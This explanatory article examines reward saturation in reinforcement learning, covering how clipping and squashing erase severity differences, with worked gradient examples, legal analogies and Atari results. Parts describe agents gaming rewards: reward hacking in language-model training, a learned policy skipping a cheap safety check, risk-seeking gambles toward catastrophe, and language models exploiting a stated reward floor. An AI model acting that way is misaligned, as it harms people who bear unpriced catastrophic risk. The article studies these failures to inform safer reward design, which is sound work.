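# Reward saturation: when training gives bad and catastrophic outcomes the same score

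## What is reward saturation, and how does a reward change behaviour?

In reinforcement learning, a machine acts, the outcome gets a numerical score (the reward), and training adjusts the machine to raise its expected total reward. Reward saturation occurs when the reward scale flattens, so that outcomes beyond some point get the same or nearly the same score. Suppose a designer gives +1 for a success, -1 for a minor failure, -10 for a serious harm and -1000 for a catastrophe. Many training systems clip rewards to the range from -1 to 1, replacing any number outside that range with the nearest limit. After clipping, the success still gets +1, but the minor failure, the serious harm and the catastrophe all get -1.

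The designer's numbers recorded severity, meaning how much harm an outcome does, not just whether it counts as a failure. Clipping removed that information before it reached the learner, so the rewards give it no reason to prefer the minor failure to the catastrophe, however long training lasts. Engineers flatten rewards because very large numbers make training unstable. The flattening matters little when all the failures in a task are about equally bad, but it can matter a great deal when one of them is a thousand times worse than another.

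### From a reward to a change in behaviour

A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities that depends on the situation. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the idea with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. Its policy decides whether to switch the heater on at a given temperature, and it earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random. Over many trials it comes to heat the room when cold and to stop when warm, because those choices earn more. (This reward already has a flat bottom. A room at 60°F and a room at 20°F both earn 0.)

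Actions often pay off late, so training works with the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment onwards. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value V(s) of a situation s is the return to expect from it under the current policy. Write Q(s, a) for the return to expect after taking action a there. The advantage is then the difference

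A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

or how much better or worse the action is than the policy's own average in that situation. Policy-gradient methods use the advantage to change the policy's parameters θ:

change in θ ∝ A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. A positive advantage moves the policy in that direction, and a negative one moves it the opposite way, making the action less likely. Lambert shows that subtracting the value leaves the average update unchanged. It also makes individual updates less noisy.

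Suppose a policy has four actions, each leading to a different one of the four outcomes, and chooses each action 25% of the time. With clipped rewards the average is -0.5, so the success has an advantage of +1.5 and every failure has one of -0.5. In the simplest kind of policy, one average update with a step size of 1 raises the probability of the success to about 35.5% and lowers the probability of each failure, whether minor or catastrophic, by the same amount, to about 21.5%.

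With the original rewards, the average is -252.5 and the advantages are +253.5, +251.5, +242.5 and -747.5. The serious harm has a positive advantage because its reward is far above this policy's average. Once the policy almost never causes the catastrophe, the average rises to about -3.3 and the advantage of the serious harm drops to about -6.7.

Getting there is difficult because training learns from samples. If the serious harm is sampled first, an advantage of +242.5 at the same step size makes the policy choose it almost every time. A step a thousand times smaller prevents this, but the first average update then lowers the probability of the catastrophe from 25% to 20.6% and leaves the probabilities of the other three actions within a tenth of a percentage point of one another. Engineers limit rewards to avoid problems like these.

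Three pieces of machinery recur in modern training:

- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in each update. It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate values. PPO has a clip of its own, but that one acts on changes in probability and leaves the reward alone.
- Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without a critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
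- A reward model is a neural network that scores outputs where no program can check them. Developers usually train it on judgments of which of two answers is better, and in the standard design only the difference between two scores has a meaning, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing.

### Clipping, squashing and normalisation

People loosely use several words for operations that change a reward in quite different ways. The table applies each operation, as well as plain division by 1000, to the same four numbers.

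| Outcome | Original | Clipped to [-1, 1] | Sigmoid | Symlog | Normalised | Divided by 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | +1 | +1 | 0.731 | +0.69 | +0.587 | +0.001 |
| Minor failure | -1 | -1 | 0.269 | -0.69 | +0.583 | -0.001 |
| Serious harm | -10 | -1 | 0.000045 | -2.40 | +0.562 | -0.01 |
| Catastrophe | -1000 | -1 | 0 (to hundreds of decimal places) | -6.91 | -1.732 | -1 |

Clipping leaves rewards inside a set range unchanged and replaces any reward beyond it with the nearest limit, so all rewards past the same limit become equal. It became standard on Atari games because it let researchers use the same settings for every game. The highest possible scores run from 10 to 89 million, depending on the game, according to Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*. *Learning values across many orders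 of magnitude* had already pointed out in 2016 that clipping gives the same reward for eating a ghost as for eating a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man.

Squashing passes rewards through a smooth curve such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. Mathematically, the sigmoid keeps all four outcomes in order, but the scores for the serious harm and the catastrophe are only 0.000045 apart, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the catastrophe's score to exactly zero.

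Other curves compress values without flattening out. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023) use one called symlog, sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), which preserves the sign and order of values and grows without limit. They apply it inside the networks that predict rewards and returns, then reverse it when reading the predictions, which restores the original scale.

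Normalisation subtracts an average from each score and divides by a measure of spread. (Lambert calls this "whitening" and keeps "normalization" for rescaling to between 0 and 1.) It keeps different scores distinct, but makes each one depend on the others in the batch. The serious harm gets +0.562 when the catastrophe is in the batch and -1.39 when it isn't. With the catastrophe included, the three milder outcomes also end up within 0.025 of each other.

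The choice among these operations can determine whether training works. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a small language model with PPO against a reward model and compared ways of reshaping the scores to reduce reward hacking, in which a policy finds outputs that score well without being good. They measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, correcting for length. The rate was 0% with clipping at one standard deviation either side of the running average, 0.03% with normalisation, and 70.8% with a sigmoid of the difference between an answer's score and that of a reference answer.

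### The floor and the ceiling

A reward can saturate at its floor, the lowest score the training signal can give, or at its ceiling, the highest. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward saturation" only for the ceiling. In the case it describes, a model answers a mathematics problem correctly eight times and gets the top mark each time. GRPO relies on score differences between answers in the same group, so the model learns nothing from these eight.

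They also show that a model can still learn from saturated data. Training a small model on such problems with standard GRPO raised its average benchmark score only from 28.15 to 28.93. When they had the model write two deliberately wrong solutions for each group of eight, which restored a contrast between right and wrong answers, the score reached 31.53.

The mathematics is the same when every answer in a group earns the lowest score, because there is again no difference between the scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that when most answers in a group share a score, the group's contribution to the update shrinks towards zero, however many of them were wrong. The consequences can be worse at the bottom of the scale, where identical scores can hide the difference between a nuisance and a disaster, than at the top, where they hide the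 difference between a good answer and an excellent one.

Designers have separate reasons for setting a ceiling and a floor on reward, and a reason for one does not automatically justify the other. Fu and colleagues argue for a ceiling because reward hacking sets in at very high scores, and a lower ceiling did reduce it in their tests. They regard the low end of the scale as relatively safe to optimise. But the sigmoid they recommend is flat at both ends, so it also adds a floor, which this part of their argument does not justify.

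*LongR* (2026) is a method for training language models to reason over long texts. Its reward could not exceed 1 but had no lower limit, so a variant deliberately adds a floor by replacing any reward below -1 with -1. With this floor, the average score on a test of long-text reasoning rose slightly, from 36.23 to 36.98. In this task, a very negative reward marks an unhelpful passage rather than harm to anyone.

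### Bounded rewards need not saturate

Limiting the size of a reward does not have to destroy information about severity. Dividing the four rewards by 1000 gives 0.001, -0.001, -0.01 and -1, which all lie between -1 and 1. The ratios between their differences stay the same, and the catastrophe is still a hundred times worse than the serious harm. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change which policy is optimal, a standard result that *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) restates with a short proof. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, rescaling rewards linearly between the running minimum and maximum gave a win rate of 67%, close to the sigmoid's.

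However, the success and the minor failure are now only 0.002 apart, so random errors can easily hide the difference. Suppose every reward carries a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. At the original gap of 2, one trial of each outcome is enough to tell them apart. At a gap of 0.002, it takes about 20,000 trials of each before the difference in averages reaches twice its standard error. The rewards still contain the information. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) covers random reward errors that average zero, under which the basic policy-gradient estimate remains correct on average. But the errors add variance, so the learner needs more data.

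This holds only if the error does not shrink along with the rewards. If everything in the training signal were divided by 1000, a larger step size would undo the change. But real systems contain terms that don't depend on the reward. Language-model training, for example, commonly adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a bonus for keeping some randomness. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of these terms in language models that act over several turns. It sorted prompts into six groups by how much the rewards varied between attempts at the same prompt. The part of the update from the task grew steadily with that variation, while the part from the penalty and bonus was the same in every group. Where rewards barely differed, the penalty and bonus dominated the update.

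A training signal can reliably distinguish only a limited number of levels, and one extreme value can leave few of them for the rest. Hafner and colleagues divide returns by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, because dividing by the full observed range would let outliers shrink the other returns too far. They leave small returns unscaled to avoid magnifying noise.

The critic can also represent values too coarsely to distinguish small differences. In one setup, Sullivan and colleagues used 255 bins to cover values from -15,000 to 15,000. Neighbouring bins were about 118 points apart, while a success and a minor failure differ by only 2. Wide ranges seemed to hurt learning on the Atari game Breakout, possibly for this reason. The evidence is modest, since performance also fell only slightly when they cut the range to 1.

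Some differences between scores should be removed because they reflect error rather than quality. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a reward model's score as true quality plus an error, and treat scores as tied if they differ by less than a chosen tolerance. For example, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers when a model is asked to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. One popular reward model scored these answers -1.3 and -19.3, and gave -18.8 to an incorrect one. A policy trained on gaps like these learns the reward model's quirks. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues prove that merging scores into a few levels can remove the spurious gaps and keep the real ones, if the errors are small compared with real differences in quality. This merging also gives different answers the same score, but it is harmless because the levels follow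 true quality. Clipping the four outcomes at -1, by contrast, merges levels that the designer had deliberately set far apart.

Designing a reward therefore involves deciding which outcomes should get clearly different scores, even when nobody makes that decision consciously. *Internalizing Geometric Law* (2026), which trains models to produce drawings that satisfy exact geometric constraints, makes the decision openly. One of its rewards is e^(−E/10), where E is the total squared error, and it uses 10 to spread the scores of partly correct drawings as widely as possible. Errors of 1 and 10 earn about 0.90 and 0.37. Errors of 100 and 1,000 both earn less than 0.0001, which is reasonable for drawings because a badly wrong one is as useless as a hopelessly wrong one.

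## What does an agent learn when minor and catastrophic failures score the same?

An agent trained on clipped rewards still learns to avoid failure, because every failure scores less than a success. Problems arise when it cannot avoid every failure, or when it can have fewer minor failures by accepting a risk of something much worse.

### Training pushes hardest on the commonest failure

Suppose a policy stores one number θₖ, called a logit, for each action k, and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax formula:

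pₖ = exp(θₖ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

Its expected reward is J = Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ. A small increase in θₖ raises pₖ at the rate pₖ(1 − pₖ) and lowers every other probability pⱼ at the rate pₖpⱼ. Adding up the effects on the expected reward gives

∂J/∂θₖ = pₖ(1 − pₖ)rₖ − pₖ(J − pₖrₖ) = pₖ(rₖ − J).

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula to analyze how fast policies improve. The term in brackets is the action's advantage, and the factor pₖ appears because the policy tries common actions more often. Harm affects the formula only through the reward rₖ, so if two failures have the same reward, the size of the push against each one depends only on its probability.

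If a policy succeeds 65% of the time, fails in a minor way 30% of the time and causes a catastrophe 5% of the time, its expected reward J with clipped rewards is 0.3. The gradient is then -0.39 for the minor failure and -0.065 for the catastrophe. One update with a step size of 1 cuts minor failures from 30% to 15.9%, but catastrophes only from 5% to 3.7%. With the original rewards, the gradient would be about -47.5 for the catastrophe and positive for the minor failure.

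A theorem by Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describes how the odds between two outcomes i and j change over time, if the updates are exact and very small:

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here a stands for the advantage. Sinha and colleagues use the result to explain why a policy with several equally good answers tends to settle on one of them, because the most likely answer is reinforced the most. Failures have negative advantages, so the effect reverses. The more common failure declines faster, and the two failures become closer in frequency.

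The agent eventually becomes equally likely to make either kind of failure. When two actions have the same reward, the gradient formula keeps the difference between exp(−θᵢ) and exp(−θⱼ) constant throughout training. Both quantities grow without limit as the failures become rarer, so their ratio approaches 1. In the example, catastrophes make up 14% of failures at the start and about 36% by the time the policy fails only 1% of the time. That policy's average clipped reward is 0.98, close to the maximum, but its average on the designer's original scale is about −2.6.

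This calculation treats each action's logit as a separate number. In a neural network, the same parameters affect many actions, so an update against a minor failure may also raise or lower the probability of a similar-looking catastrophe. The direction depends on the network, and the clipped reward does not correct it.

Catastrophes become rarer in absolute terms. Mei and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, this kind of policy converges on the best action, and its shortfall in expected reward after t updates shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. In the four-outcome example, with equal starting probabilities and clipped rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their bound implies that the probability of failure is below 80/t. After 8,000 updates it is below 1%, and a third of the remaining failures are catastrophes. If a reliable success is available in every situation, clipped and original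 rewards therefore eventually lead to the same policy. Clipping matters when some failures remain, as they usually do in hard tasks.

### A penalty for drifting preserves the old odds

Under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, weighted by a constant β, the best policy has a simple form:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of producing output y. For two outputs with the same reward, the exponential factors cancel, so the odds between them stay exactly where the starting model had them. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works through the case in which every output is simply right or wrong, and *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) gives the corresponding result for any number of reward levels.

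If the starting model has the probabilities in the example above and β is 1, training with clipped rewards reduces minor failures from 30% to 5.8% and catastrophes from 5% to about 1%. There are still six minor failures for every catastrophe. With the original rewards, the odds of a catastrophe relative to a minor failure would shrink by a factor of e⁹⁹⁹.

Whether catastrophes are rare among failures therefore depends on the starting model. Relying on that model may be good enough if earlier training already made catastrophic outputs extremely unusual. But Dymetman warns that the formula describes an ideal optimum that real networks usually cannot represent exactly. He argues that with a weak penalty, they tend to concentrate on a handful of high-scoring outputs instead.

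### When every option fails, training stops

In some situations, a policy can choose only between a minor failure and a catastrophe. Both score -1 after clipping, so J is also -1 and the gradient for each action is zero. A policy that chooses the catastrophe half the time will keep doing so. With the original rewards, its gradient would be about +250 for the minor failure and about -250 for the catastrophe.

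The gradient is also close to zero when the options score nearly the same. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the expected gradient for an input is at most a constant times σ^(2/3), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for the model's outputs on that input. The bound doesn't depend on the average reward, so the gradient vanishes whether the outputs are uniformly terrible or uniformly excellent. The paper extends the result to PPO.

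Razin and colleagues also looked for this problem in a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of them, the starting model's outputs scored poorly and almost identically on many inputs, and reinforcement learning did little to improve those outputs. Increasing the learning rate did not solve the problem, but a short round of supervised training on example answers helped more. On some datasets, supervised training on only 1% of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward obtained after supervised training on all of them. The experiments show that learning stalls when scores are equal, but because they measured text quality, they don't show how often all of a real system's options are harmful.

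### Gambles that clipping makes attractive

Besides being indifferent between failures, the agent can come to prefer the worse policy, because clipping changes the value of probabilities as well as outcomes. The table compares three pairs of policies.

| Policy | Average clipped reward | Average original reward |
|---|---|---|
| 90% success, 10% minor failure | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 95% success, 5% catastrophe | 0.90 | -49.05 |
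| Certain minor failure | -1 | -1 |
| 1% success, 99% catastrophe | -0.98 | -989.99 |
| Certain success, after a precaution costing 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 99% success, 1% catastrophe, without the precaution | 0.98 | -9.01 |

In the first pair, an agent trained on the clipped reward accepts a 5% risk of catastrophe to eliminate a 10% risk of minor failure. On the original scale, a minor failure scores 2 points less than a success and a catastrophe scores 1,001 points less, so eliminating the 10% risk would justify a catastrophe risk of at most about 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

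In the second pair, a guaranteed minor failure already earns the lowest possible score, so the agent does better by gambling on any chance of success, however small. With the original rewards, it would need a 99.8% chance of success before it risked a catastrophe to escape a minor failure. A Go program rewarded only for winning has a similar incentive to gamble once it is losing, as does a language model that gets the same score for a wrong answer as for declining to answer.

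Smooth squashing weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. If the rewards pass through a sigmoid, the agent takes the gamble whenever the chance of success exceeds 36.8%. Using symlog values directly as the reward raises that threshold to about 82%. Keeping the outcomes in the right order guarantees sensible choices only when the outcomes are certain.

The last pair concerns a safety check that reduces reward by 0.05 and prevents a 1% risk of catastrophe. Preventing that risk is worth about 10 points on the original scale but only 0.02 after clipping, so the agent learns to skip the check. This may be the most ordinary of the three cases, since it requires only a safeguard that slightly reduces reward, not a desperate situation.

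### Clipping each step counts events

In tasks with many steps, clipping usually applies to each step's reward before training adds the rewards up. Two minor failures then subtract 2 points from the total, while one catastrophe subtracts 1, so an agent that must choose between them will choose the catastrophe. One later success also fully offsets a catastrophe, although under the designer's original rewards it would take a thousand.

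The total penalty then depends on how the designer divides harm into events. The agent loses 1 point for a chemical spill that does 1,000 points of damage in one step, but 1,000 points if the same spill does 1 point of damage in each of 1,000 steps. An agent that can influence the timing would learn to do all the damage at once.

Clipping the total reward for the whole task, instead of the reward for each step, creates a different problem. Suppose the total cannot fall below -1. If one minor failure with no successes brings the total to -1, a catastrophe on the next step doesn't lower it any further.

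### Why a floor always favours some gambles

The gambles above are examples of a general result. Let x be the value of an outcome on the designer's original scale and u(x) the reward that training gives for it. Suppose that u never decreases as outcomes improve, is not constant, and stays above some floor m however bad the outcome gets. Then u cannot be concave over the whole range.

A curve is concave if the straight line between any two of its points never rises above it. An agent with a concave reward never prefers a gamble to getting the gamble's average outcome for certain. A convex reward curves the other way and encourages gambling. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use this link between curvature and risk-taking to build agents that are deliberately cautious or risk-seeking.

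The proof is short. Since u is not constant, there are two outcomes a < b with u(a) < u(b). Let s be the slope between them:

s = (u(b) − u(a)) / (b − a) > 0

If u were concave, its slope could only stay the same or get steeper as outcomes got worse. For every x below a, that would mean

u(x) ≤ u(a) − s(a − x).

The right-hand side falls without limit as x falls, so u would eventually drop below m. But m is a floor by assumption, so u cannot be concave.

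It follows that for some gamble, the average reward is higher than the reward for the average outcome. The agent will therefore still take the gamble at slightly worse odds, even though it then does more harm on average than accepting the original average outcome for certain. The closer the agent is to the reward floor, the worse the odds it accepts. With sigmoid rewards, an agent facing a serious harm that is sure to happen would risk a catastrophe for about a 1 in 16,000 chance of success.

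A reward can encourage such gambles without having a floor. Symlog has no lower limit, but it falls more slowly as losses grow, so it is convex for losses. Suppose a guaranteed serious harm scores -10, and a gamble with a 99.1% chance of a minor failure and a 0.9% chance of a catastrophe also averages -10. With symlog, the guaranteed harm scores about -2.4 and the gamble averages about -0.75, so this reward favors the gamble. People seem to behave similarly. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory of human choice models losses with a convex curve, and Shen and colleagues note that this makes people risk-seeking when they stand to lose.

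The proof applies only if outcomes can get worse without limit. If the designer knows that nothing can be worse than -1000, a reward function that is linear from the best outcome to the worst is both bounded and concave, so it gives the agent no reason to seek risk. Dividing the four rewards by 1000 gives such a function. Its floor doesn't make different outcomes score the same, because only the worst possible outcome reaches it.

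The drawback is that a concave curve is never steeper among mild outcomes than it is on average. If rewards must lie between -1 and 1 and cover outcomes from -1,000 to +1, the rewards for a success (+1) and a minor failure (-1) can differ by at most 0.004, which is easy to lose in noise. Underestimating how bad outcomes can get also causes problems. If an outcome worth -5,000 turns out to be possible, its reward must either fall outside the bounds or equal the reward for an outcome worth -1,000.

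### Agents that can lose only what they have

A floor can arise without anyone clipping rewards. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that start with a budget, add their rewards to it and have to stop when it reaches zero. An agent with budget b that causes an outcome worth R experiences only

max(−b, R).

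Economists call this limited liability, because someone else bears any loss beyond the agent's budget, b. The agent's payoff can't fall below −b, and this floor rises as the agent gets poorer.

The main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's remaining patience. The user can end up satisfied (+10), neutral (+1), dissatisfied (-20) or very dissatisfied (-100). Asking for more detail always leaves the user neutral. A moderate answer satisfies the user 90% of the time and otherwise leaves them dissatisfied, for an average of 7. An extremely detailed answer satisfies the user 95% of the time and otherwise leaves them very dissatisfied, for an average of 4.5. With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant can lose at most 10 from either kind of dissatisfaction. The averages become 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the extremely detailed one, so the assistant chooses the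 latter.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues turn this into a theorem. In its simplest form, the agent has one round left and too little budget to cover even the smallest possible loss. It therefore loses the same amount, b, in every bad outcome. If one action's expected gain from good outcomes exceeds every other action's by at least b, the agent will choose that action, whatever its bad outcomes are. A smaller lead can also be enough. In the example, the extreme answer leads by only 0.5, and the agent still chooses it.

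A larger penalty does not help, because the agent already ignores everything below the floor. The assistant would behave the same way if extreme dissatisfaction were worth -10,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer has to make another action more attractive, and they can guarantee that this works only if some action shares no possible outcomes with the harmful one. Their agent's floor comes from the rules of its environment. A designer who has clipped the rewards can move the clip, which is easier.

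But in the model, an agent that runs out of budget loses all future rewards, so it often becomes very cautious when many rounds remain. Something similar can happen with clipped rewards if a catastrophe ends the task, but only while the agent expects to do well. If it expects ten more successes, a catastrophe loses it 1 point and the rewards for those successes, while a minor failure loses it only the 1 point. If it instead expects 20 more minor failures, it loses 19 fewer points by ending the task with a catastrophe.

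In a simple coin game, the better first choice depends on how many rounds there are. A player with $1 chooses each round between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The gold coin pays nothing on average, so without a floor on losses there would be no reason to choose it. With the floor and three rounds to play, starting with gold gives an expected final budget of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver, but with ten rounds silver is the better start.

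Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the game to five language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, which all reason at length before answering, chose gold in the three-round game and silver in the ten-round game. The two models without extended reasoning chose silver in both games, and so did the reasoning models in the short game when told to answer quickly. The trial was small, and the researchers present it only as an illustration. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer in the ten-round game is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model counted the full $10 loss against a player with $1 and so chose silver without taking the floor into account. The trial suggests that a capable planner can find and exploit a floor that it reads about in a prompt, but it did not test how training on clipped rewards would affect a model.

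### The same problem in law

Economists studied this problem in the design of punishments long before it arose in machine learning. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974; first published in 1970) explains the problem with punishing every offence as harshly as possible, even when larger fines cost the state no more to impose than smaller ones. If the law executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, someone who has decided on an assault has no reason to stop short of murder. A thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000. Economists call the missing incentive marginal deterrence. Clipping also removes this incentive, because it gives every failure the maximum penalty.

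Lighter penalties for small offences leave room to punish serious ones more heavily. *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) uses a formal model to show that among less harmful acts the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal. A designer with a fixed range of rewards might likewise give small failures much less than the full penalty, although training has problems, such as noise, that the model does not include.

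Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studies people who cannot pay for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability. Suppose a $2,000 precaution would reduce the chance of the larger accident from 10% to 5%. It would prevent $5,000 of expected harm but save the person only $1,500, so they would not take it. Shavell proves that when people are liable for any accident they cause, those with few enough assets take no care, and that above that level of assets, care increases with wealth.

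The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes people pay only if they took too little care. Escaping liability completely can make proper care worthwhile even for someone who could never pay for the accident. Shavell's result suggests that designers who can observe precautions as well as outcomes could get around the floor by rewarding the precautions. In the earlier example, an agent skipped a safety check because the check reduced its reward by 0.05 and brought a benefit of only 0.02 after clipping. A bonus of 0.04 for carrying out the check would change its choice and fit easily within the clipped range.

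## What happened in games when agents saw only clipped or win-loss rewards?

The first large test of clipped rewards was on Atari games. Between 2013 and 2015, DeepMind developed the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play many of them. The network estimates the expected return from each possible action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. To use the same settings for every game, DeepMind clipped all rewards to the range from -1 to 1, so eating a ghost worth up to 1,600 points in Ms. Pac-Man counted as much as scoring one point in Pong. DeepMind also clipped the errors in the network's predictions.

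Pong's rewards always lie between -1 and 1, so clipping changes nothing there. In most of the other games, the rewards are larger than 1, and an agent trained on clipped rewards learns to score as often as possible instead of as much as possible. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt and colleagues call this a good rule of thumb for Atari that does not carry over to other domains. They also built a method that works without clipping, which made it possible to compare agents trained with and without it.

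### Learning from the full score

The method, Pop-Art, rescales what the network has to predict. In Q-learning, the network moves each prediction towards a target Y, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next situation. Pop-Art keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of these targets and trains the network on

(Y − μ) / σ.

Multiplying the network's output by σ and adding μ gives a prediction on the game's own scale. Each new target changes μ and σ, though, and by itself this would shift the predictions for every other situation as well. Pop-Art prevents the shift by adjusting the weights w and the bias b of the network's last layer at the same moment:

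w_new = (σ / σ_new) w

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new) / σ_new

Suppose past targets have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then a catastrophe produces a target of -1000. If each new target has a weight of 0.0001 in the running averages, the mean moves to -0.1 and the standard deviation to about 10. After rescaling, the catastrophe's target is about -99.5, while a success's target of +1 becomes 0.11 and a minor failure's target of -1 becomes -0.09. The gap between the catastrophe and the minor failure is still about 500 times the gap between the minor failure and the success. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that with this weight every rescaled target stays between -100 and 100, so a single extreme outcome cannot wreck the network.

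Pop-Art was first tested on a toy problem with rare, very large targets. A small network learned to output the values of binary numbers below 1,024, but every thousandth example had the answer 65,535. Standard training needed a small step size to remain stable with these outliers, so the network barely improved between them. Rescaling the targets without adjusting the last layer allowed a step size ten times larger, but each outlier then made the predictions for small numbers worse. Pop-Art also adjusts the last layer, so it could use the larger step size without this problem.

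The Atari experiment compared three versions of an improved DQN across 57 games. With full rewards and no rescaling, the typical size of an update differed between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single step size could suit them all. Clipping cut this factor to a little under 10,000, and Pop-Art with full rewards cut it to less than 100. The table gives some of the final scores, all counted by each game's own rules.

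| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped rewards | Full rewards with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 68 | 102 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |
| Skiing | -17,098 | -4,337 | -9,022 | -13,585 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with clipped rewards treated ghosts and pellets alike, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent went straight for the mothership, which brings many points and opens the next level. The agent with clipped rewards ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved and scored higher. Part of the reason is that both agents discounted the future so heavily that they planned only a dozen or so seconds ahead, which made seeing the true size of rewards less useful to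 the Pop-Art agent.

Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. The median difference, measured relative to human performance, was only +0.4%, but a few very large gains pulled the mean up to +34%. The comparison also changed both the rewards and the way the network learned from them. Star Gunner's collapse to below random play looks more like a training failure than the result of a different goal.

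In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) took on the harder task of training one network to play all 57 games, without telling its policy which game it was playing. Their version of Pop-Art keeps a separate mean and standard deviation for each game, so that games with large scores don't dominate the updates. With full rewards, the standard agent's median score was 0.3% of human level, and Pop-Art raised it to 107%. With clipped rewards, the median was 59.7% without Pop-Art and 110.7% with it. Clipping therefore greatly improved the standard agent's score but made little difference when Pop-Art was already correcting for differences in scale. Clipping also only partly evens out the games' scores, because games differ in how often they give rewards.

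Clipping still works well as a rule of thumb. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) describes agents with clipped rewards as "blind to large reward events" and names Bowling and Skiing as games that this can make impossible to solve. In Bowling, for example, an agent with clipped rewards earns as much for knocking down one pin as for knocking down nine. Yet clipping produced the best average score across the 57 games when the paper compared several scaling methods on the same agent, including one that compresses large values with a square root. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents trained on the clipped reward could finish with higher scores than agents trained on the real one, the reverse of the 2016 result. The experiments used only one training run per game, so results for individual games are weak evidence.

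The same researchers also trained an agent to estimate value under both clipped and full rewards. Before each episode, it chose which reward to pursue based on which had recently earned the higher real score. When the estimates were properly balanced, this agent did much better than agents that pursued only the full reward. Schaul and colleagues think access to the clipped reward explains a good part of the improvement. This suggests that a clipped reward can help an agent learn even when it measures success poorly, as long as another part of the system tracks the real score.

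### Atari has few large losses

Nearly all of this evidence concerns large gains, such as the ghosts and motherships that agents missed because of clipping. Most Atari games never subtract points, and an agent that loses a life loses only the rewards it would have earned later. These games therefore have no large penalties that clipping could make look small.

Skiing is one exception, since it gives large negative rewards at every step. Clipping hides their size, but in the 2016 comparison the agent trained on the full penalties did worse than the one trained on clipped ones. Schaul and colleagues offer a likely explanation from experiments with a different agent. A new network predicts values close to zero, but the true values in Skiing are far lower, and it can take 500 million frames before the average prediction is accurate. When they started the network's predictions at a suitable negative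 value, the agent passed human level in fewer than two billion frames. Agent57, an earlier and more elaborate system, had needed 78 billion. Evidently, showing an agent the full penalties is not enough if the network then spends most of its training learning what they add up to.

The closest thing to a catastrophe in these games is an unintended score reset in Asterix. The six-digit score counter returns to zero at a million, which gives the agent a reward of -1,000,000 in a single step. The best policy is to stop scoring just before the reset. With clipping, the reset gives a reward of only -1, and the next positive reward of any size cancels it, so the agent has no reason to stop.

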